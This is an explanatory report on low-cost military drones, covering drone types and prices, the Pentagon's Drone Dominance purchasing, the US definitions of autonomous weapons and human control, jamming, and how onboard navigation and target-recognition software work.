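# Low-cost autonomous drones in war: military adoption, purchasing rules and human control over targeting and surveillance

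## Cheap military drones and the degrees of autonomy

A drone is an aircraft with no person on board. A pilot flies it over a radio link, software steers it, or the two share the work. Armed forces have for decades used large drones that cost millions of dollars each. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, much cheaper drones have spread. Most cost between a few hundred dollars and some tens of thousands, and armies buy them in bulk and expect to lose them. Many now carry software that can recognise a vehicle in a video image, or complete an attack after the pilot has lost contact. The main dispute about these weapons is how much of an attack people may hand to that software. The dispute is hard to follow without defining some terms, because soldiers, manufacturers and diplomats use the word "autonomous" for quite different things.

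### Five kinds of drone

Troops use reconnaissance drones with cameras to watch the enemy and correct artillery fire. The most common one in Ukraine is the Mavic, a consumer quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors) made by the Chinese company DJI. A recent model costs under $2,500, flies for about 50 minutes and can operate about 30 km from its pilot. Soldiers also hang grenades under Mavics and use them as bombers. Armies buy purpose-built models too. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Army wants its platoons to have a quadcopter that weighs less than 5 pounds (2.3 kg) and flies for 30 minutes, and has picked the Skydio X10D and Teal's Black Widow. For battalions, it wants a heavier aircraft that has a range of 40 to 60 km and can fly for five to ten hours (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

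First-person-view (FPV) drones come from drone racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target. It typically carries a 2 kg warhead, and ordinary models have a range of about 20 km. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* gives a price of around $400, though a thermal camera or a fibre-optic control cable can raise that by half.

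An FPV drone that explodes on its target is technically a one-way attack drone, but the term usually refers to bigger aircraft that fly much further. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a propeller aircraft that Russia builds in large numbers. It carries about 45 kg of explosive at roughly 190 km/h, and some have flown more than 1,200 km. Estimates of its price differ. Euronews (2026) put it at €25,000 to €40,000, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's drone revolution is forcing Europe to rethink the economics of war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put it at $35,000 to $60,000. The US copy of the design, LUCAS, has a range of 804 km and costs $10,000 to $55,000, according to a Pentagon fact sheet reported by FlightGlobal. US forces first fired it in combat in Iran, shortly before a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Drones described as cheap can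 cost much more than this. Ukraine's own deep-strike drones cost between $110,000 and $300,000, according to Defence Blog.

A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can circle over an area and wait for a target. Ranges vary from around ten kilometres for the smallest, which a soldier can carry in a pack, to several hundred. Prices are harder to determine. UNITED24 Media reported that the American company Anduril sold Taiwan 291 Altius drones for more than $1 million each, but that price included training and support, so it overstates the cost of a single drone.

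Interceptor drones hunt other drones and need speed more than range, since the target is coming towards them. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) described two types in Ukrainian service: cheap FPV airframes that catch a Shahed in the last kilometre before its target, and faster pursuit drones that work from further forward. Euronews gave a price range of €1,000 to €4,000. The Sting, a widely used model, costs about $2,500, according to a Just Security article on Ukraine's drone industry, and newer fixed-wing interceptors cost about twice that.

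### What "commercial-grade" means

People call many of these aircraft "commercial-grade", which can refer to the airframe, the electronics, the software or the whole aircraft. A DJI Mavic used at the front is the same model sold to civilian photographers, with its software altered to stop it broadcasting its position and identity. Ukrainian forces depend on the Mavic but have no say in how DJI develops it.

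Workshops, and even volunteers at kitchen tables, assemble FPV drones from commercially available motors, cameras, radios and flight controllers, most of them Chinese. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers, describes the FPV drone as a general-purpose platform. It can serve as a guided weapon with a fixed explosive, a bomber with a release mechanism, a scout with better sensors, or a radio relay that extends the reach of other drones. Ukrainians classify FPV drones by propeller size, and have moved from 7-inch models to 9- and 10-inch ones that lift more and fly further.

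The software is often civilian in origin as well. Ukrainian firms take open-source computer-vision programs, which researchers wrote for ordinary image recognition, and train small models on small sets of battlefield footage. These models run on small, inexpensive chips. A firm can sell the chip, its software and sometimes a camera as one module, which fits an FPV drone, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground robot. A rival would struggle to copy the model's training and the encryption that protects it, but CSIS found that an adversary needs only weeks to copy the hardware.

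"Commercial-grade" describes where a drone's parts come from. The drone may still be sophisticated, and the law may still bar a given army or police force from buying it.

### The steps of an attack

Any attack from the air follows roughly the same steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. A person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, track it as it moves, decide to attack it, strike it, and assess the damage.

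People still do most of the work in a drone unit. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), a typical mission with a single FPV drone takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

Software can automate any one of these jobs without automating the others. To find targets, programs scan hours of reconnaissance video or sort the sounds that microphones pick up. Automatic target recognition identifies an object in the image as, say, a tank or a truck. According to the Ukrainian interviews, it does this at an average distance of about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. Tracking software keeps the object in the frame while it moves. Terminal guidance steers the drone through the last part of the flight, which matters most when jamming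 has cut the radio link. Assessment can also be partly automated. Some Shaheds carry mobile-phone modems, apparently so that the Russians can tell which drones got through and where the others came down.

Automating the decision to attack takes little extra engineering once software can label objects and attach confidence scores, because developers can set the drone to attack everything above a certain score. People remain involved at that step mostly because of policy and doubt about whether the labels are right. When CSIS did its interviews, Ukrainian forces had automated recognition and navigation on some of their drones, but people still decided whether to engage.

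A drone can be highly automated and still leave every choice of target to its operator. People often use the term "autonomous drone" loosely because they overlook this distinction. Ukraine has no legal definition of the term, and CSIS found that the Ukrainian military often uses "autonomous" to mean only "unmanned".

### The three US classes

The most widely quoted definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The definitions here come from the 2023 text.

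What separates the classes is who selects the target, where "selecting" means identifying a particular target, or a particular group of targets, for engagement.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may automate almost everything else. The automated tasks the Defense Department lists are acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking selected targets, timing the shot and homing in on the target.

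An *autonomous weapon system* can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" once someone has switched it on.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* also selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The directive classes it as a kind of autonomous weapon, although people often present it as a midpoint between the other two categories.

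The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches degrees of autonomy to more popular terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a "human in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons have a "human on the loop", and unsupervised ones have a "human out of the loop". These terms are useful but unofficial. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy was reissued in 2023, pointed out that the Pentagon's policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop" and does not require one. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains.

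### One truck under each class

Suppose that an army truck is carrying ammunition along a road behind the front, and a drone unit wants to destroy it.

If a pilot steers an FPV drone by hand all the way into a truck, people have made every decision. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover the weapon, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually.

Suppose the drone has terminal guidance. The operator sees the truck on the screen, judges that it is military, and marks it. Eight hundred metres from the truck, jamming cuts the link, and the software keeps the truck in the camera's view and steers the drone into it. This is a semi-autonomous attack because a person chose the truck, even though the software took over the flying. It would still be semi-autonomous if the operator had marked a particular convoy of three trucks and left the software to pick one, because the convoy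 is a specific target group. "Trucks of this model" would not qualify, because the Defense Department states that a general class or type of target does not count.

In an operator-supervised attack, the unit sends the drone to a five-kilometre stretch of road with instructions to attack military trucks, before anyone has seen one. The software finds a truck, labels it, selects it and turns the drone towards it, while the operator watches a box appear around the truck on the screen and can call off the attack. **The software, rather than a person, therefore chooses which truck to attack.** The operator has little time to intervene, because a drone that recognises its target at 1 km and flies at 100 km/h arrives in 36 seconds. Intervening also requires a working radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the drone must either break off or continue the attack unsupervised.

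In a fully autonomous attack, the unit gives the same instructions as in a supervised one and then has no further part in it. The machine makes the same decisions as it does under supervision, but a person can no longer stop it. People still choose the road, the hours, the kind of target and whether to launch, and the legal and diplomatic arguments are about whether those choices amount to enough control.

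Some real cases will be hard to classify. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator selected the group, but the group no longer exists. The directive does not settle how strictly its limits apply, so it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

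### What a weapon can do and what its users permit

The same drone could have attacked either the truck that the operator marked or the truck that the software picked. Whether the operator or the software chose the target might depend on a setting or an order to the crew.

Anduril's Altius is the clearest example in the Just Security article of a gap between what a drone can do and what it is allowed to do. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. By that account, the Altius was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could plausibly operate as an autonomous one. This gap is not new. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, could already detect,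 attack and destroy enemy radars by itself, and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Just Security concludes that autonomy is a matter of choice as well as engineering. That is right as a description of use, and the Pentagon's directive partly supports it by defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. But the Pentagon does not rely on intent alone. Its approval rules treat a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, and commanders may not switch or modify a weapon for an unapproved kind of use. The distinction is much harder for anyone outside the unit to check. Wreckage may show what software a drone carried, but not necessarily which mode the crew had chosen, which is one reason claims about autonomous attacks in combat are so hard to settle.

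Software outside the drone may select the target. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the definition should also cover command software, which can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and direct many drones at once. Suppose such a program identifies the ammunition truck in a reconnaissance feed and sends its coordinates to a drone with no recognition software. If nobody approved the choice, no person selected the truck, and inspecting only the drone would not reveal that.

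## Why armed forces are buying cheap drones in large numbers

Armed forces are turning to cheap drones for four reasons. Shooting a drone down can cost far more than building it, jamming cuts drones' radio links, soldiers to fly them are scarce, and governments fear that a rival will master the technology first. Armed forces buy in bulk mainly because of cost, and they are interested in autonomy mainly because of jamming and the shortage of soldiers.

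### The cost of shooting them down

Air-defence planners compare the two sides' spending with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of an interception divided by the cost of the attacker's weapon. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker.

Russia began launching Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in late 2022, and Ukraine often had only expensive missiles to fire back. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, estimate that one of these drones costs $20,000 to $50,000 to produce. An American AMRAAM missile costs over $1 million, and a missile for the Soviet-designed S-300 system about $1.3 million. By 2025 Ukraine also had interceptor drones. The study prices them at close to $1,000, though the widely used Sting costs about $2,500. These prices give the following ratios:

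| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $20,000 drone | Ratio against a $50,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-300 missile | $1.3 million | 65 | 26 |
| AMRAAM missile | $1 million | 50 | 20 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Cheapest interceptor drones | $1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Kostiuk and colleagues give a cost ratio of roughly 26 to 1, which matches an S-300 missile fired at the most expensive drone in their price range. Elsewhere they put the average Shahed at $30,000 to $80,000, and at $80,000 the same missile gives a ratio of about 16 to 1. The defender therefore spends far more than the attacker despite the uncertainty about the Shahed's price. Interceptor drones such as the Sting cost far less than a Shahed. Eight Stings cost as much as one $20,000 Shahed, so the defender can miss seven times and still break even.

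The number of drones launched makes the problem much worse. CSIS counted about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's air campaign in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Firing a $1 million air-defence missile at each drone would have cost Ukraine about $5.3 billion that month, while the drones would have cost Russia about $265 million at $50,000 each. Air-defence missiles are also slow to build, so a defender may run out of them even if it can afford more.

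When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace on 10 September 2025, NATO responded with Dutch F-35 fighters. They fired missiles costing nearly $2 million each at foam decoys worth about $10,000, so each missile cost about 200 times as much as its target.

The ratio of interceptor price to drone price leaves out the value of what the drone was going to hit. A $1 million missile that saves a $50 million power station is worth its price, even if the drone was far cheaper. The ratio is therefore more useful for judging how long a defender can keep firing than for deciding whether to fire at one drone. It also omits the cost of the radars, microphones and crews that an interceptor needs to find its target. Before it had many interceptor drones, Ukraine had to put machine-gun teams on pickup trucks and build a network of thousands of acoustic sensors that recognise a Shahed's engine.

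The favourable cost ratio between interceptors and Shaheds is not permanent. From the summer of 2025, Russia built jet-powered Shaheds that fly at 250 to 500 km/h, too fast for most guns and some interceptors. That autumn it also fitted rear-view cameras to some drones, because interceptors usually approach from behind. Faster interceptors will probably cost more, but jet-powered Shaheds also cost more than the earlier ones.

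### The scale in Ukraine

Fighting along the front uses far more drones than raids on cities do. Ukrainian companies built over 2 million FPV drones in 2024, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Travis Metz, who manages the Pentagon's purchases of small attack drones, told senators in March 2026 that Ukraine had built about 4.5 million drones in 2025, nearly all of them small, and would build about 6 million in 2026. He put their price at $500 to the low thousands of dollars each (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Money now limits Ukraine more than factory space does, because the government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce.

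Russia also builds millions of small drones. For long-range attacks, it bought the right to produce Shahed drones under a $1.75 billion agreement with Iran and set up a plant at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. The plant was to build 6,000 by 2025. By October 2025, Russia was launching almost 6,000 Shahed-type drones a month.

CSIS estimates that drones now fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. People often confuse this figure with the share of casualties that drones cause. Kostiuk and colleagues put that share at under 10 per cent in 2022 and 70 to 80 per cent by 2025, apparently based on a Ukrainian drone-unit commander's statement. At the Senate hearing, one senator put it at "more than half" and another at about 75 per cent. Drones very probably cause most of the casualties, but nobody has published a count that establishes the exact share.

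### Jamming, and the fibre-optic answer

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and its video back. A jammer disrupts the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In 2022 Russian jammers weighed several tons and travelled on trucks. During 2023 both sides developed jammers weighing 1 to 30 kg that a soldier could carry, while operators at listening posts identified the frequencies the other side's drones were using. Pilots boosted their signals, moved their antennas and changed frequencies, and jammer operators adjusted in response.

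One way to avoid jamming is to control the drone by cable instead of radio. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass cable, which unwinds behind it as it flies and carries the commands and video. Jamming can't disrupt this link, and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The drone can fly just above the ground, along trenches and inside buildings, where a radio link would normally fail.

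Ukraine experimented with the idea in 2022 but had trouble producing the drones in quantity. Russia increased production in late 2024 and used them in retaking most of the territory Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. Russian models usually fly 10 to 25 km, though some reports give ranges of 50 or even 65 km.

The fibre-optic cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to steer, and it can snag on trees or buildings. A pilot who misses can't circle back for a second run. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reported a price of about $1,500 for the fibre-optic night version of one Ukrainian-designed drone, the Shrike, compared with as little as $300 for the most basic daytime version. Night equipment accounts for some of the difference. Ukrainian troops have also found that rotating barriers of barbed or razor wire damage or sever cables lying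 across the ground.

Software that can finish an attack without the pilot is the alternative to fibre-optic control. The head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, estimated that simple targeting software adds about $150 to a drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. That should make it much cheaper than fibre optics. In 2025, however, the software still handled moving targets badly. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, judged fibre optics "far more effective", and many drone crews agreed.

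Controlling a drone by cable protects it from jamming but still requires a pilot, which may be why armies also want autonomy.

### Too few people to fly them

One FPV strike usually takes three to six people, so flying twenty drones at once, each with its own crew, would take 60 to 120. Ukraine needs those people elsewhere, since it is fighting a country with a much larger population. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, its former commander-in-chief, has said that Ukraine lacks both the people and the money for a large-scale war and has to make up the difference with technology.

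Air defence faces the same shortage. Russia launched an average of about 170 Shahed-type drones a day in October 2025, often in large groups on particular nights, and each interceptor normally needs a pilot close enough to reach the target. Kostiuk and colleagues found that guarding towns this way took soldiers the army needed at the front. The Ukrainian charity Dignitas proposed mixed teams of three civilians to every soldier, with the soldiers keeping control of the armed drones and jammers.

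Automation reduces the need for crew most when it lets one person direct several drones. Terminal guidance makes the pilot's job easier, but the pilot still has to fly the drone to the area and find a target. According to Euromaidan Press, human pilots struggle with more than five drones at a time, whereas software might eventually manage hundreds. People would still have to charge the batteries, fit the explosives and carry the drones forward. Software is the only solution to the crew problem that would let the number of drones grow much faster than the number of people. CSIS calls it "the only way out", which is too strong because Ukraine can also recruit civilians.

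Using drones to keep people out of danger also spares richer armed forces the effort of rescuing downed crews. When the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, it used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to bring home a crew of two.

### Fear of falling behind

Zaluzhnyi expects that by 2027 people will be fully or partly out of decisions about which targets to attack, and that the first side to achieve this may win the war. American officials and analysts often reason the same way. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at its March hearing that the US drone industry and the Pentagon were both "years behind the curve". Owen West, then the Pentagon's senior adviser on small drones, said the department had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a type of drone that its adversaries get for about $500. Senator Jeanne Shaheen had just returned from Odesa,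 where Ukrainians told her they weren't using American drones because they cost too much and weren't advanced enough.

The price gap is a good reason to change how the Pentagon buys drones. The claim that the first side to master autonomy will keep its lead is much weaker. Many of the people making it are asking for money, and the war in Ukraine has so far given it little support. Ukraine tried fibre-optic drones before Russia did, but Russia was the first to build them in quantity. Both armies study captured equipment and copy what works. On this evidence, producing a new design quickly and in large numbers has mattered more than inventing it.

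Fear of a rival can also keep growing, because each country's purchases give the other a reason to buy more. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia is learning from each use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. This is a fair argument for the testing CSIS recommends, but it doesn't show how many drones any country should buy.

### Drone Dominance

Replicator, which began in 2023, was the Pentagon's first big attempt to buy cheap autonomous systems in bulk. It aimed to field thousands of them within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. The current effort began in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the military to buy more low-cost American drones. In a July memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for every Army squad to have small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026, on 30 September, according to Breaking Defense's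 *Drone Dominance* (2026). Congress provided $2.5 billion for small drones, including just over $1 billion for FPV drones.

The Pentagon used that money to set up the Drone Dominance Program. The program holds a competition, called a Gauntlet, about every six months and orders drones from the companies that do best. The Pentagon planned four rounds, with fewer winners, larger orders and lower prices each time. It published the quantities and prices in advance so that companies could invest in factories before they had a contract.

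The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. About 100 service members, most of them from the Army, Marine Corps and special operations forces, flew drones from some 25 companies after only two hours' training on each. They had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 km away, then attack targets at shorter range in an urban area. Afterwards they said whether they would take each drone to war. A fibre-optic Shrike, entered by the British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner, came first with 99.3 points, almost 12 ahead of the American runner-up. The organisers didn't test the drones against jamming, where a fibre-optic cable helps most, so the result is an uncertain guide to the value of fibre.

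The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, added night flying and counter-drone defences. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported 1,858 flights by 23 types of drone from 19 companies. Officials said all 11 types they tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24 per cent of drones had reached 10 km in the first round. Range has evidently improved, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the 24 per cent is a share of individual drones rather than types, and the companies at Fort Carson had already passed a qualifying round.

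Later rounds are meant to test more autonomy, including one operator controlling several drones and drones attacking moving targets without communications or satellite navigation. So the Pentagon is using the same orders to lower prices and to work around jamming and the shortage of pilots.

### How many drones the Pentagon has bought

Official totals for the programme conflict, partly because officials have quoted plans as if they were orders. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan, which was to buy about 340,000 drones over two years. The first 30,000 would cost $5,000 each, and the price would fall to $2,300 by the last round. At the March hearing, Wicker expected 300,000 drones by 2027, and Metz hoped for a final price below $2,000.

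By June there were two figures for drone orders in the first round. In the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, Metz said that the Pentagon had "ordered 30,000" (the administration now calls the Defense Department the War Department). Breaking Defense (2026) found 20,000 on the programme's public order tracker, from 10 of the 11 winning companies. Third-placed Napatree had no contract yet. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the tracker showed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered on 25 August.

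| Date | Source | First-round orders | Delivered | Planned total | Price per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | U.S. Army | 30,000 planned | – | About 340,000 over two years | $5,000, falling to $2,300 |
| March 2026 | Senate Armed Services Committee | 30,000 promised within days | – | 300,000 by 2027 | $5,000, falling below $2,000 |
| June 2026 | War Department | 30,000 | A first batch, with nearly 2,000 more shipped | More than 200,000 by 2027 | $5,000, falling to about $3,000 |
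| June 2026 | Breaking Defense | 20,000 | 2,960 shipped | – | – |
| 25 August 2026 | Roblin | 22,320 | 13,440 | – | – |
| September 2026 | Harper | About 30,000 | – | More than 200,000 by 2027 | – |

The tracker's figures are more believable because they list orders by company. Even the label "delivered" needs careful reading, since several companies' drones had arrived but were still awaiting inspection. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones after the second Gauntlet.

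The lower target of 200,000 drones is now the usual figure, and it appears on the Drone Dominance Program's website. The budget has stayed at about $1.1 billion, so the average has risen from around $3,200 a drone for 340,000 drones to $5,500 for 200,000, which is more than the price in the first round. The actual price could be lower, since some of the money may go on testing and other costs, and the stated target of "more than 200,000" allows for a larger number. Still, cutting the target by 140,000 suggests that the program is not confident of reaching $2,000 a drone.

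### Larger drones, Iran and a new command

Besides FPV drones, the American effort includes larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced the Pentagon's Replicator program in late 2025, handles both. It started with $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested roughly $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much, according to CSIS.

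By then, US forces had used such drones in combat. On 3 December 2025, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, announced that it had deployed the military's first squadron of one-way attack drones, Task Force Scorpion Strike. The squadron flew LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, and launched one from the deck of the warship USS Santa Barbara, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). On 28 February 2026, the squadron attacked Iran. DroneXL reported that the targets were command posts of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, air defences and missile launch sites, and that each drone cost $35,000.

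At the Senate hearing five days later, Senator Jack Reed spoke of hundreds of one-way attack drones in the campaign. No witness said how many had hit their targets. Senator Mark Kelly asked whether AI was helping to choose the targets. Major General Steven Marks, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would discuss what was inside LUCAS only in a classified briefing. The strikes show that the United States can use a cheap long-range drone in war, but they provide little evidence of how well it works.

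Iran fired back with drones of its own, and some of them caused American casualties. This may explain why the Pentagon then bought mostly counter-drone systems. In July 2026 Hegseth put offensive and defensive unmanned systems under a single manager (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). By November that manager's office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command for about $782 million. Over 24,000 of these were for defence against drones and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The Pentagon said the deliveries were turning the cost-exchange ratio in America's favour, but that will depend on what each interception costs in practice.

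On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' separate drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander, and sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo's summary of the command's mission ends with "winning the cost exchange". Congress has yet to pass the legislation needed for a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it doesn't act.

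### China and Europe

China starts from a much stronger industrial position. Wicker said that its companies hold more than 90 per cent of the world market for small non-military drones, helped by tens of billions of dollars in state subsidies. They also make most of the motors, batteries and other parts that go into Ukrainian and Russian drones. This is evidence of what China could build in a war, but much weaker evidence of what its armed forces have bought or how well their crews can fly.

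Europe's most urgent problem is defence. Kostiuk and colleagues want NATO's European members to build cheaper missiles, add interceptor drones and save their best missiles for the most dangerous targets. They consider training and factories that can expand quickly more important than a large stock of drones. Some of the technology is coming from Ukraine. Ukrainian companies are opening European subsidiaries to get access to funding, and the French company Alta Ares has been testing an interceptor in Ukraine.

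### Doubts about buying in bulk

American industry has not kept up with the orders. The first-round companies were due to deliver half their drones in two and a half months and the rest within about five. After more than five months, only three of the 11 had finished, and 60 per cent of the drones had arrived. Roblin blames a shortage of parts, especially motors, batteries, chips and sensors, because US law bars the military from using many cheap Chinese parts. Shaheen told the hearing that only one company, in New Hampshire, makes drone motors in the United States. Metz admitted that the company couldn't yet make them at scale.

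The Pentagon partly intended this. Officials knew that parts were scarce, and they wanted large orders to expose the shortages and attract investment. That is a sensible way to start an industry if the orders continue for years. If they stop after the fourth Gauntlet, companies that built factories for the military may have few other customers, because buyers elsewhere can get Chinese drones for much less.

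Obsolescence is a harder problem. Shaheen said that Ukrainian manufacturers change their designs every two weeks, and asked how the Pentagon could compete on a six-month cycle. When another senator, Mike Rounds, raised the issue again, Metz said that the software changes much faster than the airframe, and companies may often retrain their models every week or even every night. That helps when a drone's recognition software is out of date, but a software update can't add a spool of cable or install a different radio.

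Senator Mazie Hirono asked where the Pentagon would store 300,000 drones and how soon they would be out of date. Metz said they would be stored for months at most, because troops would use up hundreds of thousands a year in training. That largely solves the storage problem, but it also means that much of the money pays for trained pilots and working factories rather than a wartime stockpile. Pilots and factories would probably be more useful in a war than a warehouse of two-year-old drones, but the training is expensive. Using up 200,000 drones a year would cost $1 billion at the first-round price, or $400 million if the price fell to $2,000 each.

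The war in Ukraine may also be a poor guide to other wars. Neither side controls the air over the front, and Kostiuk and colleagues partly attribute the rise of small drones to this. They warn against treating drones as a replacement for air power. An army whose aircraft could attack freely would still want FPV drones, but it might not need them for 80 per cent of its strikes. Cheap long-range drones are also limited by their light warheads, which can start fires at a refinery or force it to shut for repairs but do little damage to a hardened bunker.

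The range problem would be clearest in a war with China over Taiwan. An ordinary FPV drone flies about 20 km, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. Troops on the island could use FPV drones against a landing, but nobody could fly one there from a distant base. Metz conceded to Hirono that many of the drones he was testing wouldn't suit many missions in the region, and Marks said the military needed one-way attack drones with a much longer range.

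LUCAS, which can fly about 800 km, comes closer to what they need. At $35,000 each, 100,000 of them would cost $3.5 billion, far more than the whole Drone Dominance budget but a small part of the $54 billion request. If Congress grants anything close to the full request, the number of long-range drones available for a Pacific war will probably depend more on how fast factories can build them than on their price.

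## How onboard software guides a drone to its target

More autonomy will ease the jamming problem and the shortage of pilots only if the software works. The software performs up to five tasks: locating the drone, finding possible targets in the camera image, tracking one as it moves, steering the drone into it, and dividing the work among several drones. Most Ukrainian products do one or two of these and leave the rest to a pilot. An early error carries through to the later tasks, so a drone that locks onto a tractor by mistake can be steered accurately and still hit the wrong target.

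### Navigating without satellites

Jamming can drown out satellite navigation, and spoofing can replace it with a false signal that gives the drone the wrong position. Visual navigation avoids both problems by using a camera. The software compares live pictures of the ground with satellite images that the crew loaded before take-off. When it matches the roads, rivers and contours below, it estimates the drone's position, and the autopilot uses that estimate to correct the course. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry described this method for "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 km behind the front. Between matches, a drone can estimate its movement from how the ground shifts from one picture to the next, a technique called visual odometry. Small errors add up, so the position estimate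 drifts until the software finds another match.

Onboard guidance matters most on long flights. CSIS describes a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the border and routes of more than 1,000 waypoints that take Ukrainian drones around Russian air defences.

Matching fails when the ground has few landmarks or no longer resembles the stored images. Snow can cause this if developers haven't trained the software for it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Fog or low cloud can hide the ground completely. Skydio's early system worked only below 30 m because its cameras picked up too few features for stable flight at greater heights. The company later raised the limit to 300 m. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer supplies Ukraine with terrain-matching drones, told Euromaidan Press that the matching network is one piece among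 "35 other things that need to work well".

People often fly the last part of a drone's route even when the target is a refinery, where reaching the right place is nearly enough. CSIS found that operators mainly used manual control for the final approach of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit many Russian refineries. Janes reported that a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass in September 2026 that most Ukrainian drones attacking targets inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes by themselves. The source said operators still control some of those aimed at high-value targets.

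### Recognising a target

Automatic target recognition software draws labelled boxes around objects in video frames and gives each a confidence score. Developers train the model on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting it until its labels match. Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a large labelled collection of battlefield images and lets approved companies train on the parts that suit their cameras and flying heights. The ministry tests models on separate pictures, including tanks in different colours, under nets or hidden in bushes, so a model can't score well just by memorising its training set.

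The model has to run on the drone, because a jammed drone can't send its video elsewhere for analysis. It must process 30 or more frames a second on battery power. A more powerful computer would add to the cost of an aircraft that probably won't come back, and its weight and power use would reduce the drone's range or the explosives it could carry. The Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy uses a computer that costs around $15, according to the League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies*. Small models can also be better at a narrow job. The ministry's team found that several of them, each trained on one kind of footage, analysed drone video more accurately than a single general model. Narrow models are also quick to retrain, but they are more likely to fail when the season, the camera or the enemy's paint changes.

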